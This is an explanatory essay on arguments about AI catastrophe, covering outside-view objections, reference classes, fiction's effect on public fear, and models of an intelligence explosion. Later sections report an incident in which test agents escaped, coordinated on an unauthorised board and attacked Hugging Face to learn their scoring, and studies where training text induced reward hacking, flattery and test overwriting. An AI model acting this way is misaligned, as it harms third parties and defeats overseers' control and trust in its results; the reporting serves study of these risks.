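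One of Cegłowski's objections, if correct, strengthens his opponents' case for fearing superintelligence. He said that people can't build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing flawless moral rules for a machine that will rewrite itself thousands of times. Gray agreed, and said that designers should therefore give AI limited tasks and plan for mistakes.

For the outside view, Cegłowski imagined visitors in robes and beads who come to the door and explain that a UFO is on its way. After an hour their case seems impossible to refute. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience tells you that this is a cult. Cegłowski saw similar signs among people who worry about superintelligence:

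- They multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities, and conclude that nothing else is worth working on.
- They tend to accept a whole set of strange beliefs together, including tiny machines that can build anything, the conquest of the galaxy and the resurrection of the dead.
- They give more credit to people with more outlandish ideas.
- They discuss something that nobody can test by experiment, which he called "string theory for computer programmers".

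The last of these was a fair description in 2016, but researchers have since been able to experiment on AI systems that deceive people and break rules.

Much of this half of the talk on Idle Words is about a different question, which is how such a belief changes the people who hold it. Cegłowski thought it made rich technologists see themselves as Batman and ignore the poverty around them in California. He compared their promises with those of the communist authorities he remembered, who excused every shortage by saying they had to fix the world first. If he is right, the belief does harm, but it could still be true. Gray replied that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on how impressive the physicist Leo Szilard was.

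Gray also gave a more general answer. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, and a gambler who knew only this would have bet against the Wright brothers and lost. Gray accepted that an idea's cranky appearance is a reason for doubt, but thought it mattered much less once you had heard the arguments. A long queue outside a restaurant is useful information until you have eaten there, and similarly, someone who has examined the case for superintelligence no longer needs to guess its quality from the people who make it. Gray wrote that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that you have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart.

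Gray proposed that a good objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. Calling someone a clown fails this test, because you can do it whether he says that 2 + 2 = 4 or that 2 + 2 = 5. Gray thought outside-view objections fail it too. His example was Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whom he credits with saving a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this at the start of his career, a critic could have objected that almost nobody in history had done anything of the kind.

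But that critic would have been reasonable. Nearly everyone who expects to save a billion lives is wrong, so a listener who knows nothing else should doubt the next person who says it, and change his mind when the new wheat grows. The outside view does distinguish true claims from false ones on average, although it misses every exception. Gray partly conceded this when he wrote that missing every "first" is acceptable if experiments are cheap, but a fatal flaw if they are not.

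Gray's test also applies to his own method. An argument is useful to a listener only if they find arguments for true conclusions more convincing than arguments for false ones. Gray's advice therefore suits people who can find the mistake in a bad argument about AI, while Cegłowski's advice is better for anyone who would have believed the visitors in robes after an hour.

Gray ended by listing five beliefs and said that giving up any of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that AI can use computing power to improve itself in a loop, doubling its ability in a time closer to weeks than years. Measurements could disprove this without anyone knowing why Gray believed it.

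### Which past cases to count

Cegłowski's visitors belong to an obvious reference class, but the intelligence explosion could belong to several. In April 2026 Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* listed fear of AI as the latest in a series of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through air attack. People later expected the same of radioactive fallout, then of the "nuclear winter" that soot from burning cities might cause. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources and poisonous pollution. Palladium also includes the fear that global warming will make the planet uninhabitable, though that outcome is still open.

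Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and you know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The table applies this rule to four classes used in this dispute. The counts in the first and third rows are illustrative.

| Reference class | Record | Chance for the next case |
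|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end, supposing there were 200 | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |
| Technological apocalypses in Palladium's essay | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| Periods when AI researchers thought they were close to human-level AI, supposing there were two | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Past transformations that Gray mentions | 4 of 4 | 83% |

Nobody should believe any of these figures, but they show how much the estimate depends on the choice of class. It also depends on how one counts the cases. If the three nuclear and military fears count as one case and the four industrial fears as another, Palladium's record becomes 0 of 2, and the estimate rises from 11 to 25 per cent.

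If a prophecy of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so the list would contain no successes however great the danger had been. This reasoning does not apply to most of Palladium's cases, because the collapse of a civilisation would leave survivors to record it.

Some of the predictions Palladium cites may have failed because people acted on them. According to the essay itself, most wealthy countries required factories to clean up their waste in the 1970s, and industry replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Warnings that lead people to prevent a disaster are not false alarms. Baldwin was also partly right, since bombing did destroy cities in the next war, but he was wrong about the scale. Palladium estimates that the Second World War and the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets, each killed about 7 per cent of Europe's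 population.

The periods of confidence among AI researchers are evidence about how reliable predicted dates are. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 and was wrong, but one could still be built later. Gray's reference class, by contrast, includes only transformations that happened. He took it from Robin Hanson, who lists the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, agriculture and industry. To estimate a chance from these, one would also need a list of great transformations that people expected and that never came.

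The first two of the four classes concern catastrophe, and the other two concern whether powerful AI will arrive at all. So someone could consistently think that superintelligence is likely, because transformations do occur, and that it will probably not kill everyone, because civilisation has survived so many predictions of its end.

Choosing a reference class requires saying how AI resembles its members. Someone who compares AI with pollution probably thinks engineers can fix its faults one at a time, while someone who compares it with the industrial revolution thinks it could replace human work in almost everything. These claims about AI need inside-view arguments. The outside view is still a useful starting point. Gray accepts that we should begin by thinking it unlikely that we live at a turning point in history, and Palladium accepts that each prediction of doom should be judged on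 its own reasoning.

Palladium explains the series by saying that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", which is a debunking argument. The essay's own history supports this only in part. It finds no popular fear during the industrial revolution that technology would end civilisation, and dates the first one to the years after the First World War, when machine guns and artillery had killed people on a scale that nobody alive had seen. The public drew too strong a conclusion, but from real evidence. If people feared an apocalypse simply because they wanted one, the fear should have appeared a century earlier.

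According to Palladium, the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't arrived after about twenty or thirty years. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong, and predicts that he never will. The demand is fair, because a forecast without a deadline can't fail, and Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving dates. AI 2027 did give dates, and in late November 2026 Pinker pointed out that its most likely year was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that its authors' medians, which ranged from 2028 to 2032, were later. Even after those years pass, the authors can say they gave a later date a 50% chance, so a single miss will be evidence against their forecasts but not proof.

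### The sceptics' record

Believers can also judge critics by their record. Alexander lists three occasions on which, he says, Pinker doubted that AI would get much better. The first was in 2019, around the time of OpenAI's GPT-2. The second was in 2022, after the psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 failed at very simple problems. For example, it could not reliably give the total when told that somebody puts two trophies on a table and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and he says Pinker guessed that they would not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in that discussion, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

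GPT-4 could count the trophies. In 2023 Pinker pointed to another failure. Models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and in the evening had also been alive in the afternoon. He wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Models soon learned to answer such questions too.

An opponent of Pinker's chose the examples on the list, and doubting exponential improvement is more modest than predicting that improvement will stop. But Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models, and all three of his misjudgements were in the same direction. They make his doubts about the next model weaker evidence. They don't support the claim that AI will exterminate humanity, and they don't affect his argument that a machine can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

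Opponents can also attribute the sceptics' views to personal motives. Pinker expressed doubts about AI catastrophe in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book in defence of progress, so an opponent could say that he has a reputation for optimism to protect. Most people would also find a future like the present comforting. These explanations are as easy to invent as the ones about believers, and we learn as little about AI from them.

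Pinker is not the only one to have expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with a strong record in forecasting, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is better evidence than Alexander's list, because nobody picked the median expert for having made a bad forecast. But it concerns test scores, and an expert could be wrong about those and still be right about when AI will change the economy. Palladium would put little weight on such surveys either way, citing the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock for the view that predictions of an event like the arrival of superintelligence are not informative.

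The believers' record is also mixed, but they have tended to expect things too early, while sceptics have tended to underestimate what the next models could do. Good was wrong about his date, and by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own marking, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in AI 2027. Aaronson wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that "the least I can do is update". They deserve credit for taking powerful AI seriously long before most computer scientists, which is a reason to listen to their argument about what a superintelligence would do. But they have no record on that question, because nobody has built one.

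## Whether fiction makes people afraid of AI

Jerry Kaplan bluntly states a common view, that the risk of extinction by AI is made up. In his September 2026 interview with Mounk, he blamed the fear on "the movies and the entertainment industry", which he said had bombarded everybody with it for years. He would not rule the risk out completely, but he compared it to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow and decide to wipe out humanity, and said that the real existential risks were biological and perhaps nuclear war. He does think AI can do a lot of damage, much as a toy can choke a child if its maker hasn't tested it properly.

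An essay in Persuasion, the magazine that Mounk founded, adds that the "terrifying fantasy" of a machine takeover could drown out sober debate about how to regulate AI. Together, Kaplan and the essay make three claims that researchers can test:

1. Fiction shapes what people imagine when they think about AI.
2. Fiction makes people more afraid of AI.
3. Fear of a future catastrophe takes attention away from the harm that AI does now.

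Someone could picture a robot from *The Terminator* without being afraid of it, or fear extinction without worrying less about losing a job. It therefore takes separate evidence to show that fiction shapes how people picture AI, that it makes them afraid, and that fear of extinction reduces their concern about other harms.

### What people imagine

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four main hopes and paired each with a fear. For example, people who hope that machines will free them from work may also fear that nobody will need them. Cave and Dihal think that control connects each hope to its fear, because a powerful machine that people welcome becomes frightening when they lose control of it.

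We can't learn what audiences believe just by listing what stories contain, so Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, put these hopes and fears to 1,078 people from an online panel chosen to represent the British population. They worded each hope or fear as a statement about what AI "might" do, without saying whether it was meant to be good or bad. Respondents said whether they had heard the idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

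| What AI might do | Heard of it | Concerned | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let us live forever (hope) | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human (fear) | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier (hope) | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships (fear) | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Become the perfect friend (hope) | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us prefer AI's company to people's (fear) | 20% | 51% | 18% |
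| Strengthen our military (hope) | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us (fear) | 44% | 45% | 30% |

Critics of science fiction have the last row in mind. Cave and colleagues call it "uprising", but the sentence they showed people doesn't mention rebellion or killing, so the 45 per cent who were concerned may have been thinking of something much milder than extinction.

People were also concerned about stories they hadn't heard before. Only 20 per cent had heard that we might come to prefer AI's company, yet 51 per cent were concerned about it, the same share as for the far better known idea that AI will replace them. Many of those concerned presumably formed their opinion when they read the question.

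The survey contains some evidence about the influence of fiction. Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. Most AI has no body, but the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) explains that films give it one because a screenwriter can most easily put a machine into a human drama by having an actor play it. Many people may well have learned to associate AI with robots from films.

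However, only 14 people, about 2 per cent of those who answered, mentioned fiction, and every work they named was a film or a television series. People often forget where a mental picture came from, so fiction's influence could be much larger. Cave and colleagues considered the number of mentions too small to support any conclusion. They also found that 48 per cent of men had heard of computers becoming more powerful than us, compared with 39 per cent of women. They suggest this is because writers and film-makers aimed science fiction at adolescent boys for most of its history.

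### Whether films frighten the people who watch them

Several surveys have found less fear among people who had seen more films about hostile machines, the opposite of what we would expect if the films made people afraid. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their dislike of robots with a standard questionnaire. They recruited 132 participants at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, where Riek was exhibiting a robot that copied people's facial expressions, and the rest online.

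People who had seen more of the films tended to dislike robots less. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films people had seen accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in their attitudes. When Riek and colleagues considered the films separately, three with likeable robots, including *Wall-E*, were each associated with slightly warmer attitudes. None of the films with threatening robots, such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had a significant effect.

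Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, surveyed 379 older adults and got a similar result. People who could remember more film robots had more positive attitudes towards robots, whatever the film robots were like, which Waddell said in a Penn State article had surprised him. In March 2020 Paul Brewer and his colleagues at the University of Delaware had pollsters interview a representative sample of 1,900 Americans. Of those who often watched science fiction, 67 per cent wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't watch any.

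These surveys count against the simplest version of Kaplan's claim, but they don't show that watching *The Terminator* makes people less afraid. As Riek and colleagues point out, people who already like technology probably choose to watch more films about it. A film might frighten these viewers a little and still leave them more enthusiastic than other people.

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, asked 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. In an article on Good Authority, they reported that people who had seen many science fiction films were more likely to oppose such weapons. This finding need not contradict the other surveys, since someone who wants better AI can still object to arming it.

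Carpenter and Young also ran an experiment, which avoids the problem that people choose what they watch. They asked half the sample about films before asking about the weapons, and the other half afterwards, to test whether reminding people of killer robots on screen made them more opposed to real ones. Overall, opposition did not differ significantly between the two halves. The reminder strengthened opposition only among people who had seen the most science fiction. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not change how many people opposed them, and few people mentioned science fiction when they gave their reasons in their own words.

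Reminding people of a film is a weak test of fiction's influence, though, because almost every adult in the United States has known about the Terminator for years, and asking about it last instead of first doesn't make anyone forget it. The experiment shows that campaigners can't easily turn people against a weapon by alluding to a film, but it doesn't show what Americans would think of AI if nobody had ever made such films.

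Fiction may affect attitudes toward AI more when an argument supports it. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which some participants saw pictures of menacing machines from films, such as Skynet, the system that tries to exterminate humanity in *The Terminator*, and others saw pictures of harmless helper robots. Participants also read either that AI would bring social progress or that it was a Pandora's box. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw the menacing machines and read the Pandora's box argument, and highest among those who saw the helper robots and read the argument about progress.

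Brewer and colleagues then interviewed the same people twice in 2020 to see how their opinions changed. Those who followed technology news became more favourable to AI. The news at the time was mostly encouraging, with 55 per cent of stories presenting AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger out of control. Watching science fiction predicted a change only in combination with other factors, such as how closely people followed the news.

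Nonfiction alone can alarm people about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans articles to read between January and May 2026, and asked for their opinions of AI before and after. Most participants read neutral explanations of AI. Some of these explanations used human terms, such as how a model "thinks", and others described the same facts without them. The wording had little or no effect on opinions.

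Another 97 people read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. After a single sitting, their opinions had changed substantially and they described AI in more human terms. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that their method could detect a change, so they didn't compare the articles with a film. One session also can't show how long the effect lasts.

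Kaplan could reply that the articles worked because decades of films had prepared readers to believe them. The Skynet experiment gives him some support. But newspapers were frightening people about thinking machines before any of the films in these studies except *Metropolis* came out. In 1946, when Turing was designing an early computer called ACE, newspapers predicted that machines would reduce people to "degenerate serfs" or make them extinct, according to Oxford University Press (2018). When the public saw a pilot model in 1950, journalists found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Those journalists had read robot stories too, so fiction may have influenced them, but they were reacting to a real machine, five years after the atom bomb had shown what a new technology could do.

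### Whether fear of extinction makes people forget present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of AI doom is a distraction. It called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and told people to stop discussing tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial as an example of critics who want to push the subject into the distant future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the charge of distraction is right only if talk of extinction caused the hype and investment around AI, and these in turn draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and worry about extinction may have grown because the investment did.

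In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of the charge that concerns ordinary people. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each participant saw either five headlines with their opening lines or none. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, immediate problems such as bias, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

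Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. The effect was small but fairly consistent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, which is 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range.

In the first experiment, concern about present harms rose by 0.18 points on the same scale, though it should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The increases in the third experiment were smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Only one result, from the second experiment, fit *Nature*'s view. People who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people, the difference disappeared.

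The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, three or four would be expected to look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. After this adjustment, the fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed the threshold.

In every group, including the one that had just read headlines about the end of humanity, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the idea that a frightened public forgets about bias and job losses. But the study tested the effect of five news headlines, and a two-hour film might affect people differently.

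It also leaves out institutions. A regulator with twenty inspectors can't send all of them to investigate two problems at once, even though a voter can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have left documented harms hard to see. One person interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* offered a possible explanation, which is that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain such vivid stories that their subject is very easy to talk about, although it may not be the greatest risk. To test this, researchers would have to follow budgets and legislation, which a survey can't do.

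### What people fear, and the events of 2026

Polls also suggest that public fear of AI owes little to *The Terminator*. In August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos found that 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent were concerned that rivals of the United States would use it to cause political chaos. Both fears could come from reading the news.

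Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about human extinction from AI have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, which are less dramatic than the extinction stories in Hollywood films. They work for organisations that want more public involvement in AI policy, so they had an interest in learning which messages work.

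Americans' concern about AI rose mainly between December 2022 and August 2023. The Pew Research Center has asked them several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023 and 50 per cent in June 2025.

Hollywood had been making films about murderous computers since at least 1968, so they are a poor explanation for a jump of 14 percentage points in eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and millions of people tried it that winter. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both were news events rather than fiction, though the poll can't show which mattered more.

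The jump also came three years before the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published that August, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test would score them.

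Kaplan told Mounk that the public had understood this "completely out of science fiction". He made several objections to the usual account:

- OpenAI had switched off the models' safety controls for the test, which he considers reasonable but likens to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens.
- The thousand agents were one program running many times in parallel, not an army that somebody had recruited.
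- Nothing "broke out", because the test environment had simply failed.
- The people responsible for the test are diverting attention from their own blame for designing and running it badly.

Most of this is a useful correction. A company that builds a leaky test environment is responsible for what gets out of it, and headlines about rogue agents make that easy to forget. But a leaky environment doesn't explain what the agents did once they had a way out. Kaplan himself says the agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, and METR found that they communicated tens of thousands of times. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. One can accept that the agents were copies of a single program with no feelings about humanity and still worry that hundreds of them did something harmful that their makers neither intended nor stopped in time.

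The July break-in cannot have caused the rise in concern that Pew measured in 2023, or the reactions of Hou and colleagues' participants, who had finished reading by May 2026. It may have caused a further rise since. To find out, pollsters would need to compare answers to the same question from just before and just after July, and separate the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings and pauses that followed.

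Fiction may still influence how people interpret the break-in. In the Skynet experiment, support for AI was lowest when frightening pictures were combined with a frightening argument. A news story about escaping machines supplies such an argument, and most readers already have the pictures in mind. Kaplan could be right that films made the break-in seem more sinister than it was, but people who worry about AI after reading about it are worrying about a real event.

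### Builders who take novels as a guide

The people who build AI also read science fiction, and it seems to inspire them at least as much as it frightens them. In *The Free Press*, the historian Niall Ferguson recounts an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, in which Elon Musk acknowledged that his ideas about AI's effects came straight from the novelist Iain M. Banks. Banks's Culture novels describe a rich and peaceful civilisation governed by benevolent AIs called Minds. Musk had already named SpaceX's floating rocket-landing platforms after spaceships in the novels.

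Musk is also one of the best-known people to have warned that AI could destroy humanity, so reading Banks hasn't made him calm about it. But he seems to have taken a goal from the novels, which counts against the view that science fiction only spreads fear. He has far more influence over AI than most people who were frightened by *The Terminator*.

Ferguson recommends novels over economic history as a guide to AI, because no earlier invention had the potential to replace humans altogether. He wants people to read books rather than rely on distant memories of films. But Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence also applies to books. Banks needed human characters, which he would not have had if his civilisation's Minds had no use for people. His novels show what a good outcome might look like without giving evidence of how likely it is.

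Engineers can also mistake a plot device for a design. Isaac Asimov invented laws that forbid his fictional robots to harm people. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says these laws have become so familiar that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them. She finds this "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device. Asimov based many of his plots on the ways they go wrong.

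Fiction can influence products more directly. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that talked in a warm, flirtatious voice, Sam Altman posted the single word "her", apparently a reference to Spike Jonze's film *Her*. In the film, a lonely man falls in love with his AI assistant but eventually loses her. The assistant represents one of the hopes on Cave and Dihal's list, the machine as the perfect friend.

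These examples show that some powerful people have favourite stories, but not how different AI would be if those people had read other books. Beth Singler, who also appears in *From Homer to HAL*, thinks that stories written mostly for and by young white men directly influence AI researchers and their work. To establish this, somebody would have to compare researchers who grew up with different stories, and account for the likelihood that people who want to build robots enjoy reading about them.

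### Stories in the training data

Mounk also raised with Kaplan the possibility that stories about hostile machines could help produce a hostile AI. Language models learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes many stories about machines that deceive and attack people. A company then trains the model to play the role of an AI assistant, and the model may base that role on what it has read about AIs.

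Researchers can test this much more cleanly than the effect of films on people, because they can train two models that differ only in their training documents. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) did so at Anthropic in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, as when a program that should fix faulty code rewrites the tests so that the faulty code passes. They trained one model on invented documents claiming that Anthropic's Claude often does this, and another on documents claiming that it never does. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples to copy.

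The model trained on text about Claude cheating became somewhat more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and it occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in programming tasks. A description of bad behaviour can therefore be enough to encourage it, though in this experiment the ordinary safety training that companies do before release removed the most serious of these behaviours.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They varied how much of the training text described AI behaving well or badly, then measured how often each model chose a harmful action in test scenarios. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of harmful choices, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut it from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Later training as an assistant weakened both effects but did not eliminate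 them.

This is good evidence that training on text about AI affects how models behave. It is weaker evidence that novelists are to blame, because the added documents were synthetic texts written for the experiment, and ordinary training data about AI includes news reports, forum arguments and research papers as well as fiction. Some of the most detailed descriptions of how an AI might deceive its makers come from people trying to prevent it. *AI 2027* may teach a model more than *The Terminator* does, since it explains how an AI could sabotage its company's research.

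Both experiments used models or training methods much simpler than those behind the leading products of 2026, and a model's choice in a written scenario may be a poor guide to what it does when it controls a computer. Fictional villains also seem to be a poor explanation for the break-in at Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to find out how their test would be scored, which is unlike Skynet's goal of exterminating humanity. Companies reward models for high scores throughout much of their training, and that would be enough to make a model focus on scoring even if its training data contained no stories about robots.

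## Whether the evidence now supports an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep speeding up because AI was doing the research. Faster progress alone isn't enough evidence of one, because people can cause that too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. This speed-up apparently happened because people had found a better way to train models.

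In an intelligence explosion, each gain has to bring the next one sooner. If AI made research twice as fast and the pace then held steady, the results would be remarkable, but that single jump would not be an explosion.

### A model with one unknown

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a simple model in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on how capable it already is. One way to write it is:

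growth rate of A = c × Aᵖ

Here A is capability and c sets the starting speed. The exponent p is the gain from better AI researchers minus the loss as ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of capability makes AI researchers 62 per cent more productive, but the next doubling takes 15 per cent more work, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.62 ÷ 1.15, or about 1.41, with each doubling, so p is about 0.5.

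The table shows what happens if capability first doubles in six months.

| p | First four doublings, in months | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | The doublings add up to about 20 months, so capability becomes infinite by then |
| 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Capability doubles every six months for ever |
| −0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 | Capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer |

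A real machine would hit some limit long before infinity. In the bottom row, capability still grows with the square of the elapsed time. Chalmers's proportionality thesis fits the middle row if every generation takes equally long to build, and the top row if smarter machines also build their successors faster.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" that nobody has given good reasons to expect explosive growth. In terms of the model, he doubts that p would stay above zero for long. One reason is that researchers use up the easy ideas first. He cites Moore's law, which by the 2010s took about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. He also expects slow steps to hold up fast ones, and physical limits to stop any trend eventually. Large increases in computing power may also bring only small increases in intelligence, as they have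 in chess programs. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't supply it.

Thorstad's opponents can also use Moore's law. The number of components on a chip doubled roughly 20 times in that period, so an eighteenfold rise in researchers means about 15 per cent more for each doubling. If ideas in AI research became harder to find at that rate, p would be positive as long as each doubling of capability made an AI more than 15 per cent more productive as a researcher, which seems a modest requirement. But ideas may become harder to find much faster in AI research than they did in chip design, and Thorstad's other objections would still stand.

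An earlier sceptical blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also starts from chess. If a machine's intelligence rises by an amount proportional only to the logarithm of the intelligence it already has, it grows barely faster than a straight line. In the model, this is close to p = −1, where successive doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months. The post concedes that nobody can know whether designing machines is like chess, but treats the possibility as enough to undermine Good's "unquestionably".

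Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that past improvements in software suggest feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research. Both sides accept the same equation but disagree about the value of p.

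### What the model leaves out

The equation leaves out experiments, which need chips. An AI that thinks of a thousand ideas a day may have enough chips to test only ten of them.

How much a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but two versions of its statistical model give opposite answers. In one, researchers and chips are good substitutes, so many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The other accounts for frontier experiments using ever larger AI models. In that version, researchers and chips are complements, and a shortage of chips would hold up progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism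 Forum, finds experts equally divided and calls for experiments on the question.

Another omission is training time. An AI can't help design its successor's successor until somebody has trained the successor, which takes weeks or months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time each loop takes the generation time. It shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity, as in the top row of the table, unless the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero. A minimum training time would therefore rule out the mathematical singularity, but growth could still be faster than exponential, so an explosion that mattered to people would remain possible.

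AI could also improve more than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: one in software alone, one that adds chip design, and one that also adds chip production. The wider loops are slower because factories take time to build, but they remove the shortage of chips that might stop the software loop. Forethought thinks a loop through all three is very likely to accelerate eventually. A sceptic who shows that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion has therefore ruled out the fastest kind, but a slower one may still be possible.

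Finally, the equation assumes that AI does all the research, but people still do much of it.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" here means that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

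The same data gave the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam a reason for doubt. In a guest post on Noahpinion that month, he called it impressive that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks, but pointed out that Anthropic's graph showed none that it had completed autonomously. Both observations are correct. A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is very fast, but an AI that does research under supervision is still not the machine Good described.

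Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026, and that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He noted that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

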